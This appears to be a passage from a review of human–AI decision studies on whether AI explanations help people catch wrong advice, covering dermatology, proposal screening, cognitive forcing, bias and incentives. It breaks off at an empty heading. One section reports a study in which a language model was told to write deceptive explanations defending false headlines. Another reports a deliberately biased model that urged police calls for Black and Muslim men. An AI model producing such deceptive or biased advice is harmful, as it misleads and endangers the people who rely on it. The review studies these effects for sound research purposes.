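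The formula implies that if a developer reduces an AI's error rate from 20 to 2 per cent, each check becomes worth a tenth as much to the person doing it, so more people may stop checking. The AI then makes fewer mistakes, but people are less likely to catch each one. The formula also depends on the decision-maker's own loss, *v*, even though most of the harm may fall on someone else. For example, a loan officer who follows wrong advice to refuse a loan may lose nothing, while the applicant goes without the loan.

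The maze studies gave explanations favourable conditions, since the stakes were low, some participants enjoyed the puzzles, and every wrong answer had a visible fault. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot necessarily tell from common methods such as SHAP whether a prediction is right. Haag makes a related point using cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when information comes in a form that suits the task. The theory can explain why a line works better than written directions in a maze, but not what an explanation should show in tasks where errors are not visible in this way.

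### Whether the answer can be checked

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps a decision-maker only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. They compare solving a maze to mathematical problems whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points are the same colour. Finding such a colouring may take a very long search, but anyone can check one by looking at each connection in turn.

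One review classified the explanations in 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether they let people verify the AI's answer. In 24 tasks, they did not. People working with the AI failed to beat the better of the two alone in 21 of these, and in the other three they succeeded but had also done so without explanations. In the five tasks where the explanation did allow verification, people working with the AI beat both the person alone and the AI alone.

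The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made the classifications themselves when they could already see the experiments' results. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, so something else about those tasks may have contributed. Complementary performance is also a demanding standard, because an explanation could lead people to reject more wrong advice than they would without it and still leave the person and the AI together less accurate than the AI alone.

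An explanation can help people reject wrong advice if it lets them check the answer themselves. Suppose an AI names the exit to a large maze and draws a route to it. A reader who traces the route to the exit without crossing a wall knows the answer is right without having to trust the AI. If the route crosses a wall, the reader has a reason to reject the answer. This check works even if the explanation is unfaithful, for example because the AI found the exit in some other way and drew the route afterwards. Fok and Weld therefore regard faithfulness as largely irrelevant to a single decision, though they accept that it matters for debugging a model.

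Suppose a model gives a defendant a 30 per cent chance of reoffending within two years. Its explanation lists the defendant's age, two previous convictions and lack of a job, and how much each contributed to the score. The judge can check whether the convictions belong to this defendant and reject the score if they don't, but cannot check the 30 per cent. If it is accurate, about three in ten defendants like this one will reoffend, and the judge cannot tell from the list which ones, because defendants with identical lists may turn out differently. A researcher could test the model by following 1,000 defendants with the same score and counting how many reoffended, but that would not test the prediction for this defendant. Neither a more faithful list nor a greater incentive to be careful would help the judge check it, although a greater incentive did help in the mazes.

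This kind of uncertainty also complicates the definition of overreliance, because a judge who treats two identical defendants identically may be overrelying in one case and not in the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the person followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. For example, someone who is right 60 per cent of the time acts reasonably in following an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even on the rare occasion when it errs. This standard is fairer to the decision-maker, but it does not reduce the harm to the person affected by the error.

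Most explanations allow a partial check of the model's answer. Fok and Weld describe a model that classifies a negative film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. A reader who looks only at the highlights will agree with the model. To find the mistake, the reader has to read the rest of the review, including the verdict that the film was terrible. But if the question is where Albert Einstein was born, and the model highlights "born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader needs nothing more to verify the answer. Whether a highlight allows verification depends on the question, which may be one reason why Haag found no clear difference between types of explanation.

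Some explanations can reveal faulty reasoning without showing whether the advice is wrong. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to distrust its reasoning. But the patient may still have cancer, and a doctor who dismisses the diagnosis for that reason could miss it. The doctor has to examine the scan from scratch, so the explanation saves no time. Even if the highlighted mark is inside the lung, the diagnosis may be wrong.

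An explanation may also let a reader notice what the model left out. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that advises whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Its score reflects the severity of COVID-19 but not emergencies caused by cancer or its treatment. The researchers gave 23 health professionals five cases with the score, then five more with the score and an explanation that included a chart of the factors behind the score. Each set contained one patient whom the tool wrongly advised sending home. One of these two patients had kidney problems and a dangerous reaction to chemotherapy given three days earlier.

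The chart showed only what the tool had used, so professionals had to know about such reactions already to notice that they were missing. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced people's tendency to follow the tool automatically, but also reinforced some participants' existing opinions and did little to help people understand the tool's limitations. Each condition included only one wrong recommendation, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the difference between the two patients.

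### Conditions for success

The accounts disagree about why people accept wrong advice, but they point to similar conditions under which an explanation could help them reject it:

1. The evidence available at the time can show that the advice is wrong.
2. The explanation directs the reader to that evidence, and it looks noticeably different when the advice is wrong.
3. Checking takes much less effort than deciding without the AI, and the reader has a reason to make that effort.
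4. The reader knows enough about the task to carry out the check.
5. A reader who rejects the advice can find a better answer.

Whether an explanation helps people reject wrong advice can depend on how it presents the information. Suppose an AI recommends halving the dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body. A bar chart attributing 34 per cent of the recommendation to kidney function gives the doctor nothing to check. If the explanation instead reads "kidney function fell to 28 this morning, from 80 last week" and links to the laboratory report, the doctor can check the figure in a few seconds. If the report shows 82, the doctor knows that the AI used the wrong figure and can keep the usual dose. If the report confirms the 28, the doctor still has to know whether such a fall justifies halving the dose, because the link would not reveal a wrong dosing rule.

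According to research on human groups that Fok and Weld review, a member who has the right answer can demonstrate it to the others only if they know enough to recognise it. An explanation of an AI's advice that a consultant can check may therefore be useless to a trainee, and averaging results over both could hide the difference. Someone who reads the explanation before forming an opinion may also become anchored to the AI's answer, which is one reason designers have tried making people think first.

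The benefit of rejecting wrong advice depends on how well the person decides alone. If a person can always tell whether the AI is right, and solves the problem alone when it is wrong, their expected accuracy is *a* + (1 − *a*)*h*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Someone who is 80 per cent accurate alone would reach 82 per cent with it, and someone who is 50 per cent accurate would reach 55 per cent. With an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would reach 98 and 95 per cent, if they did no worse than usual on the cases the AI got wrong. In the remaining 5 per cent of cases, the second person would reject the wrong advice but then make a different mistake, so the harm could still occur.

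## Written explanations by language models

In the maze experiments, people could catch a wrong answer because the line to the exit crossed a wall. A language model's reasons for a wrong answer often contain nothing so easy to spot. A model can point to a mole's uneven border when asked why it is cancerous, and to the same mole's even colour when asked why it is harmless. Both remarks may be true of the mole, but language models' stated reasons are often unfaithful, so the model may not have based its answer on either feature.

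A convincing reason should raise a reader's confidence less if the system often gives convincing reasons for wrong answers too. Suppose an AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent of its right answers come with a convincing reason. If 30 per cent of its wrong answers also come with one, an answer with a convincing reason is right 93 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of its wrong answers do, the figure is 81 per cent, only one point higher than for all its answers.

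### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in photographs. Each person judged 12 images with and without advice from an AI, which was wrong about two of them. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the explanations to justify answers that a separate classifier had already reached.

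People were 69.7 per cent accurate on their own. The table shows how their accuracy changed, in percentage points.

| Support | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. This would happen if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell more with written explanations than with the answer alone, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the four formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

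Lay people trusted the written explanations more than the heatmaps or similar images, particularly when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing. In one case the classifier mistook an atypical mole for melanoma, and the explanation said that one half of the mole did not match the other. GPT-4V applied the usual criteria for melanoma to faint or ambiguous features and rarely invented signs, so a reader who looked at the photograph again could find some support for the wrong answer.

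Some participants were wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. Before seeing the advice, they had been 65.8 per cent accurate, compared with 72.5 per cent for the other participants. The AI therefore most easily misled the people who had the most to gain from it.

### The error rate at which written reasons stop paying

These figures make it possible to estimate when a lay person would be better off with the answer alone. If the AI is wrong in a proportion *e* of cases, the change in accuracy compared with no AI is:

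- answer alone: 8.6(1 − *e*) − 14.6*e*
- answer with written reasons: 13.4(1 − *e*) − 21.1*e*

The gain and the loss are equal when 4.8(1 − *e*) = 6.5*e*, which gives an AI error rate, *e*, of 4.8 ÷ 11.3, or about 42 per cent. Below that rate, written reasons lead people to more correct decisions than the AI's answer alone. People would do better unaided than with the answer alone once the AI erred in more than 37 per cent of cases, and better unaided than with written reasons once it erred in more than 39 per cent. Written reasons therefore improve accuracy whenever consulting the AI is better than working unaided.

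A comparison of harm can give a different result, because reasons prevent some mistakes when the AI is right and cause others when it is wrong. Reasons do more harm than good if the average mistake they cause is more than a certain number of times as harmful as the average mistake they prevent. The last column of the next table shows that number.

| AI error rate | Answer alone (change in accuracy, points) | With written reasons (change in accuracy, points) | Harm ratio above which reasons add harm |
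|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +7.4 | +11.7 | 14 |
| 20% | +4.0 | +6.5 | 3.0 |
| 35% | +0.5 | +1.3 | 1.4 |
| 40% | −0.7 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 45% | −1.8 | −2.1 | 0.9 |

Most of the accuracy that people gained from the AI came from recognising harmless moles. A false alarm may cause days of worry and an unnecessary appointment, whereas missing a melanoma may leave a cancer untreated. If the reasons mainly prevented false alarms and the AI's own errors were mainly missed melanomas, written reasons from an AI that errs in 20 per cent of cases would add harm whenever a missed melanoma was more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would put the ratio far higher. If the AI's errors were mainly false alarms, the reasons would probably reduce harm. A developer who knows only the overall error rate can't tell whether written reasons would add harm or reduce it.

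The calculation assumes that people would respond to the AI in the same way at any error rate, but they might notice that an AI was wrong two times in five, and they might check a very accurate one less. Each participant also saw only two wrong answers, so the threshold of 42 per cent is rough. The gain of 8.6 points comes from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) matches the preprint on the other three figures in the formulas.

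### Physicians and the same explanations

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, which was to name a skin disease from a photograph instead of choosing between two answers. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5 per cent of the time. Seeing the AI's answer alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and seeing the answer with a written explanation raised it by 17.7 points. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. This is true of the averages, but the difference between the answer alone and the answer with an explanation was not statistically significant.

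Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, saying that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people may form an opinion from it. But the result is weaker evidence of resilience than it seems, because the physicians were right only about one time in nine and had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with a different wrong one from the AI would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate. Stronger evidence for the role of expertise is that 320 medical students who did the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did.

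Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, whose confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. This could prevent harm even if the first diagnosis were no more accurate, because a doctor who knows when a diagnosis is doubtful can order a test or refer the patient. The experiment ended with the diagnosis, so it did not test this. Physicians were also less resistant to the AI when they saw its answer and written explanation before making their own diagnosis. The proportion who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher than when they diagnosed first.

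### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

Language models also advise on decisions that have no agreed right answer. MIT Solve, a platform that supports ventures with social aims, tested such advice in its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Seventy-two experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 proposals should go on to the next round. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or that recommendation with written reasons.

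Lane, Boussioux and colleagues have changed their account of the results since their first working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024). That paper reported that screeners with either kind of AI support were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. Reasons made no difference when GPT-4 recommended passing a proposal or rejecting it on objective grounds, such as a measurable fact. When the recommendation rested on subjective criteria, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often if it came with reasons, and experts were as susceptible as everyone else. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presented the extra rejections as a sign of rigour, but they are an improvement only if the rejected proposals were the weaker ones.

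The 2025 conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), found that screeners with AI support made better decisions than those without it, whether or not the AI gave reasons. Adding reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions further. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The paper also reported signs that reasons led people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

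*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version that makes a stronger claim. In that version, recommendations alone reportedly improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not, and reasons substantially increased wrongful rejections of proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. Wright gives no figures for these effects. The statement that reasons did not improve decisions could mean that they cancelled the benefit of the advice, which would contradict the 2025 version, or only that they added nothing to it. Both versions support the narrower conclusion that screeners followed GPT-4 more when it gave reasons but did not make better decisions.

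Wrongful rejections matter more here than wrongful passes, because a weak proposal that gets through the first round faces another review, while a good one that fails is out of the competition. The people it would have served then lose any benefit it might have brought.

The newest version attributes the damage to people reading the persuasive text instead of checking the proposal. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eyes of people who received advice on a staff rota and found a similar shift of attention. When the advice came with an explanation, they looked more at the explanation and less at the rota. But their acceptance of the advice and their confidence did not change significantly, and three participants missed the explanations entirely. The 2024 working paper on MIT Solve contains some evidence in the other direction. Screeners who clicked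 more on GPT-4's objective grounds for rejection overruled it more often, especially when it gave reasons, but they may have clicked more because they already doubted the advice.

### Toning down the language

Explanations might do less harm if they were written less persuasively. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* with 320 people, who judged either whether a person's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. GPT-4o predicted the answers and was right roughly 70 per cent of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, while others also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected people's judgements to be less accurate when the explanations were more persuasive.

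The language model's explanations did not significantly change accuracy in any condition, but they did affect how much people relied on the AI. Neutral explanations significantly increased reliance compared with showing the prediction alone. Extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. A developer who removes such language from an explanation may therefore make it more influential.

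When people rely more on an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, their accuracy stays the same only if reliance on its wrong predictions rises 2.3 times as much as reliance on its right ones. The experiment's exploratory results fit this pattern. Much of the increase in reliance was on wrong predictions, so people shown explanations were worse at telling good advice from bad. About 30 per cent of people shown the prediction alone or a neutral explanation outperformed the AI, compared with about 23 per cent of those shown a persuasive explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

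*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written explanations of energy forecasts helped readers with five tasks. The explanations were of a kind that scores highly for plausibility and coherence, but they helped with none of the tasks. In one task, readers had to estimate the size of a forecast's error. Those who had the data, SHAP values and accuracy figures were right 41.7 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for those who also had the written explanation. In another task, explanations appeared to make readers worse at spotting forecasts based on abnormal data.

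That study used language models in place of human readers, so it is weak evidence about human judgement. It is more relevant to organisations that use one language model to check another's work. A fluent explanation could lead the checking model to pass cases it is meant to flag.

### Deceptive explanations and false beliefs

The explanations discussed so far were wrong because the advice was wrong, but someone can also instruct a language model to defend a falsehood. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied this with news headlines in *Deceptive explanations by large language models …* (2025). As Marusich and colleagues summarise the result, deceptive explanations can persuade people more than accurate explanations or none. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations strengthened belief in false headlines, and weakened belief in true ones, more than a wrong label alone did.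 Logically invalid explanations seemed less credible and did less damage.

The harm here is to the reader's understanding. Readers can forget a wrong label, but if they accept an argument for a false headline, they may reuse that argument later and repeat it to others. Systems that aren't designed to deceive can have a similar effect. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes patients who arrive at an appointment convinced by a chatbot's diagnosis, so the doctor has to both diagnose them and talk them out of what they believe.

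The finding about invalid logic suggests a defence, since readers can learn to notice when a conclusion doesn't follow. This doesn't protect them from a valid argument with a false premise, because they need outside information to find the false premise.

### Sources, inconsistencies and arguments on both sides

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. But people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

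A source helps because it gives the reader something to check outside the model's text, though opening and reading it takes time. If nobody opens the link, it may only make a wrong answer look better supported. A source also cannot settle every question. For example, a textbook page on melanoma does not show whether the border in a particular photograph is irregular enough to worry about.

A developer can have a model explain the same answer several times and show the reader where the explanations conflict. This is useful only if conflicts are more common when the answer is wrong, and even then many of the answers with conflicts may be right. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 questions, and its explanations conflict for 30 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones. The reader will see conflicts on 6 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Someone who rejected every answer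 with a conflict would reject more right answers than wrong ones, so a conflict should prompt the reader to check the answer rather than reject it.

Another approach is to have the model argue both sides. Si and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people judge factual claims. People who read a language model's explanations were faster than people who read search results and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. When the model argued both for and against a claim, people overrelied on it less but did not do significantly better than those who read search results. Presenting both arguments also hides which answer the model favours, which is useful information if the model is usually right.

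Marusich and colleagues report that Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) compared several interventions and found that a disclaimer that stayed on the screen tended to improve people's judgement of when to rely on a language model. Other interventions could reduce overreliance but made decisions slower. In an earlier experiment, Marusich and colleagues found that people made better decisions when they saw a model's uncertainty along with its prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. When they later tested written explanations on the same cases about incomes and students, the explanations did not improve decisions compared with the prediction alone.

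For the general public, Xu and colleagues suggest showing the AI's uncertainty or using similar images in place of written reasons, because comparing pictures takes more active thought. In their experiment, when the AI was wrong, similar images lowered people's accuracy by 17.0 points, which was less than written explanations did but more than the 14.6-point drop from showing only the AI's answer and confidence. These results support leaving the explanation out if the aim is to limit the harm from wrong advice.

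## Designing the decision procedure around the explanation

A developer who keeps the explanation still has to decide how people will use it. Users can make their own decision before or after they see the AI's advice. The explanation can appear every time, on request, after a delay or only in part. The AI can recommend an action or only flag a fact, and it can present the case for one answer or the evidence for several. The developer must also decide whether users can question the system, and the users' employer must decide what to reward.

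Early advice can anchor people's decisions. Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, studied 87 optometrists deciding whether to refer patients for glaucoma. The optometrists were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 60 per cent with advice from the AI, which was right 80 per cent of the time by itself. Adding either of two types of explanation brought their referrals closer to the AI's than advice alone did, but neither type made them more accurate. One type, explanations produced after the AI had reached its decision, increased reliance on wrong advice.

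### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and explained its suggested replacements with figures for carbohydrate and flavour.

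In the plain designs, the advice and explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing designs, people made a first choice before seeing them, clicked a button to see them, or waited 30 seconds for them.

| | No AI | Plain designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

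Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did far better on those meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Everyone who saw advice also saw an explanation, so the experiment measured the effect of the procedure, not of the explanation.

Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, so forcing probably made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with the plain designs and 67 per cent with forcing. If these rough figures held for other AIs, forcing would improve accuracy only with an AI that was wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. With a better AI, forcing could still reduce harm if accepting wrong advice did more harm than rejecting right advice.

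Buçinca and colleagues also compared people with a high and a low "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. They conclude that forcing mainly benefited the high scorers, which is true of the whole task, including choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, high scorers' success rate rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while low scorers' rose from 3 to 6 per cent, not a statistically significant increase. But the two groups improved almost equally at finding the ingredient to replace, high scorers from 8 to 29 per cent and low scorers from 9 to 26 per cent. Forcing seems to have helped low scorers notice the AI's mistake without helping them find the best alternative.

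People rated the forcing designs as more complex. Trust and preference fell significantly only among the high scorers, who had benefited most from forcing. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* cites the view that professionals in high-stakes work may tolerate the extra mental effort, but that consumers typically abandon systems that demand it.

Leaving out part of an explanation can also prompt people to think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions, but the missing part may be the one that would have exposed the error.

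In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians have to check the AI's advice by judging whether the chest X-rays it retrieves match the patient's. This check made clinicians more accurate, especially radiologists who were unsure of their decisions.

### Flags and recommendations

An AI can tell people what to do, or report what it has detected and leave the decision to them. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested both approaches on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line about men in mental-health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers varied the men's race and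 religion at random.

Some participants received no AI advice. Others received advice from an unbiased language model, or from one the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. The advice was either a recommendation ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence").

The table shows the odds of calling the police for African-American men relative to white men, and for Muslim men relative to men whose religion the summary did not mention. A ratio of 1 means no difference. With a ratio of 1.54, people who called the police for 40 per cent of white men would call them for 51 per cent of African-American men.

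| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American men | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) |
| Clinicians, Muslim men | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |
| Non-experts, African-American men | 1.10 (0.81–1.50) | 1.55 (1.13–2.11) | 1.02 (0.73–1.42) |
| Non-experts, Muslim men | 0.73 (0.53–1.01) | 1.72 (1.24–2.38) | 0.83 (0.58–1.17) |

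The intervals are too wide to confirm Adam and colleagues' conclusion that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. For clinicians who saw biased flags about African-American men, the interval extends to 1.65, so the flags could have produced as much bias as the recommendations did.

Flags may also have done less damage because people ignored them. Non-experts were not significantly more likely to call the police when either model raised a flag. The unbiased model's flags raised clinicians' odds of calling the police by 57 per cent, but clinicians did not respond to the biased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. A subtler bias might be harder to notice. Ignoring a correct flag could also leave a medical crew unprepared for a violent patient.

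The summaries stated race and religion outright, which may have put participants on their guard against prejudice. Suggesting them through a name or an accent might have revealed an existing bias.

### Evidence for and against several answers

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, "evaluative AI", in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system does not have to recommend anything. It can help rule out unlikely options, but the person chooses which hypothesis to examine and asks for the evidence for and against it. A doctor who suspects heart failure could see which findings support or count against that diagnosis, then do the same for pneumonia.

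Tests of the idea have had conflicting results. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared the evaluative design with a recommendation plus explanation, and with an explanation alone, in two experiments. People who used the evaluative design were more accurate and less overreliant than people who received recommendations, though slightly more underreliant. They also focused more on the evidence in front of them and less on their own background knowledge, which could be dangerous when the model lacks a crucial fact, such as the cancer patient's reaction to chemotherapy in Wysocki and colleagues' study.

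*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement in decisions when people were given evidence without a recommendation. Participants engaged little with the evidence, and their thinking resembled that of people using ordinary AI advice. Removing the recommendation is therefore not enough by itself to make people weigh the evidence.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), as its title suggests, looks for differences that a comparison of performance can conceal. It assigned 290 people to one of five conditions, ranging from no AI to evidence without a recommendation, and asked them to judge whether a theme was present. It measured how well people could detect the theme separately from how readily they said it was there. If *H* is the share of real themes that people report and *F* is the share of cases without the theme in which they report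 one anyway, the standard formulas are:

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Suppose one design leads people to detect 84 per cent of melanomas and wrongly suspect 16 per cent of harmless moles, while another leads them to detect 93 per cent and wrongly suspect 31 per cent. Sensitivity is about 2 for both designs, but people using the second miss fewer than half as many melanomas and raise about twice as many false alarms. A designer who compared only sensitivity would overlook a large difference in harm.

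### Letting people ask questions

The Co-Explainers proposal relies on people being able to question a system. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested with 120 participants whether conversation helps people understand heatmaps and similar explanations of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave the same answers on the images shown, so participants could identify the most accurate one only from the explanations. Half the participants then discussed the explanations with what they believed was a dialogue system, while the others spent 15 minutes reading about them.

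Conversation improved people's understanding, their trust in the explanations and their choice of classifier, whereas reading did not. But a human expert wrote the system's replies, so a real chatbot might do worse. The participants also chose between models and did not have to reject wrong advice about a particular case, which greater trust could make harder.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested several designs for AI assistance with 108 participants, who made decisions about meals for people with diabetes. Accuracy improved significantly when participants saw the AI's confidence, but not when the AI asked them questions or when they were asked to state their own confidence. Each design had only 18 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

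### Rewarding independent judgement

If people check advice only when it is worth the effort, as the cost-benefit account holds, an employer could pay them for the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, work out how large the payment should be. Let *P*ₐ be the probability that the AI is right and *P*ₕ the probability that the person would be right alone. Solving the problem alone costs effort λ, a right answer earns γ, and a wrong one loses β. Someone who wants the best return accepts the AI's answer when

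*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ − λ/(γ + β)

If λ is 1 and γ + β is 10, a person who would be right 80 per cent of the time alone will accept advice that is right only 70 per cent of the time. A bonus θ for each right answer reached independently changes the condition to

*P*ₐ ≥ *P*ₕ + (θ*P*ₕ − λ)/(γ + β)

When θ equals λ/*P*ₕ, which is 1.25 in this example, the last term disappears and the best choice is to follow whoever is more likely to be right.

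The researchers tested bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. Everyone saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the image themselves. One group earned 6 pence for any right answer. The other two earned 3 pence for a right answer, plus a bonus if they had classified the image themselves. The "static" bonus was 3 pence on every image, and the "dynamic" bonus was 6 pence, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

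| | No bonus | Static bonus | Dynamic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve the image, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy on images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Some people who gave the AI's answer had reached it honestly. This became much more common with either bonus, and participants said they chose to solve images just for the money, so the fall in reliance is partly illusory.

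The overall gain in accuracy from the dynamic bonus is also doubtful. A difference of 0.09 standard deviations between groups of 60 would not normally be statistically significant, but Holstein and colleagues report that this one was, using a test that gives more weight to participants with more precise results. The dynamic bonus also increased mental load, slowed people down and made them reject the AI more often on images where it was better than them.

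Participants saw no explanations, so the study cannot show whether a bonus would make people read them. A hospital or bank also could not pay the bonus until it knew which decisions were right, and that may take months or years.

### Time and workload

Even in routine work, time lost to explanations can do harm if staff hurry through later cases. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency and accuracy. Other studies of eye specialists show that explanations do not always slow people down. In *The Clinical Value of Explainable Deep Learning for Diagnosing Fungal Keratitis*, novice ophthalmologists took longer over each image with AI than without it, but explanatory maps reduced the delay. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six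 ophthalmologists screened for diabetic eye disease faster with explained AI advice than with advice alone or no AI, though the explanations added little to their accuracy.

Work may be faster because an explanation makes advice easier to verify, or because readers stop examining the case themselves. The explanation's format also matters. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* tested several formats with 22 physicians and detected no difference in diagnostic accuracy. Decision trees were associated with lower mental load, but physicians preferred and trusted highlighted text.

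A clinician who reads 60 cases a day and spends 40 extra seconds checking each explanation would add 40 minutes to the day. In *AI Workflow External Validation and Development in Eye Disease Diagnosis* (2025), clinicians took about 40 seconds to diagnose a patient without AI, and AI initially saved them about 10 seconds, so a 40-second check would take about four times as long as the time saved.

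The clinician could instead check only the cases that the AI marks as uncertain. These make up 15 per cent of the 60 cases, so the clinician would check 9 cases in 6 minutes. Suppose the AI is wrong in 6 of the 60 cases and marks 3 of those 6 as uncertain.

| Plan | Cases checked | Extra time | AI errors among the checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every case | 60 | 40 min | 6 |
| Check uncertain cases | 9 | 6 min | 3 |
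| Check uncertain cases and 5 others at random | 14 | 9 min 20 s | 3.3 on average |

Checking only the uncertain cases finds more errors per minute, but it misses any error the AI makes with confidence, as the COVID-19 models could when they relied on side markers. It would also miss many errors caused by a mistyped laboratory result or an unrecorded symptom, because the AI calculates its confidence from the data it has. Staff may come to treat every unmarked case as safe.

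The five random checks catch few errors, but they would include a confident error about once every three or four days. Over several weeks, the hospital would learn that the uncertainty marks were missing many of the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest forcing people to reflect only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

### Signs that a procedure is failing

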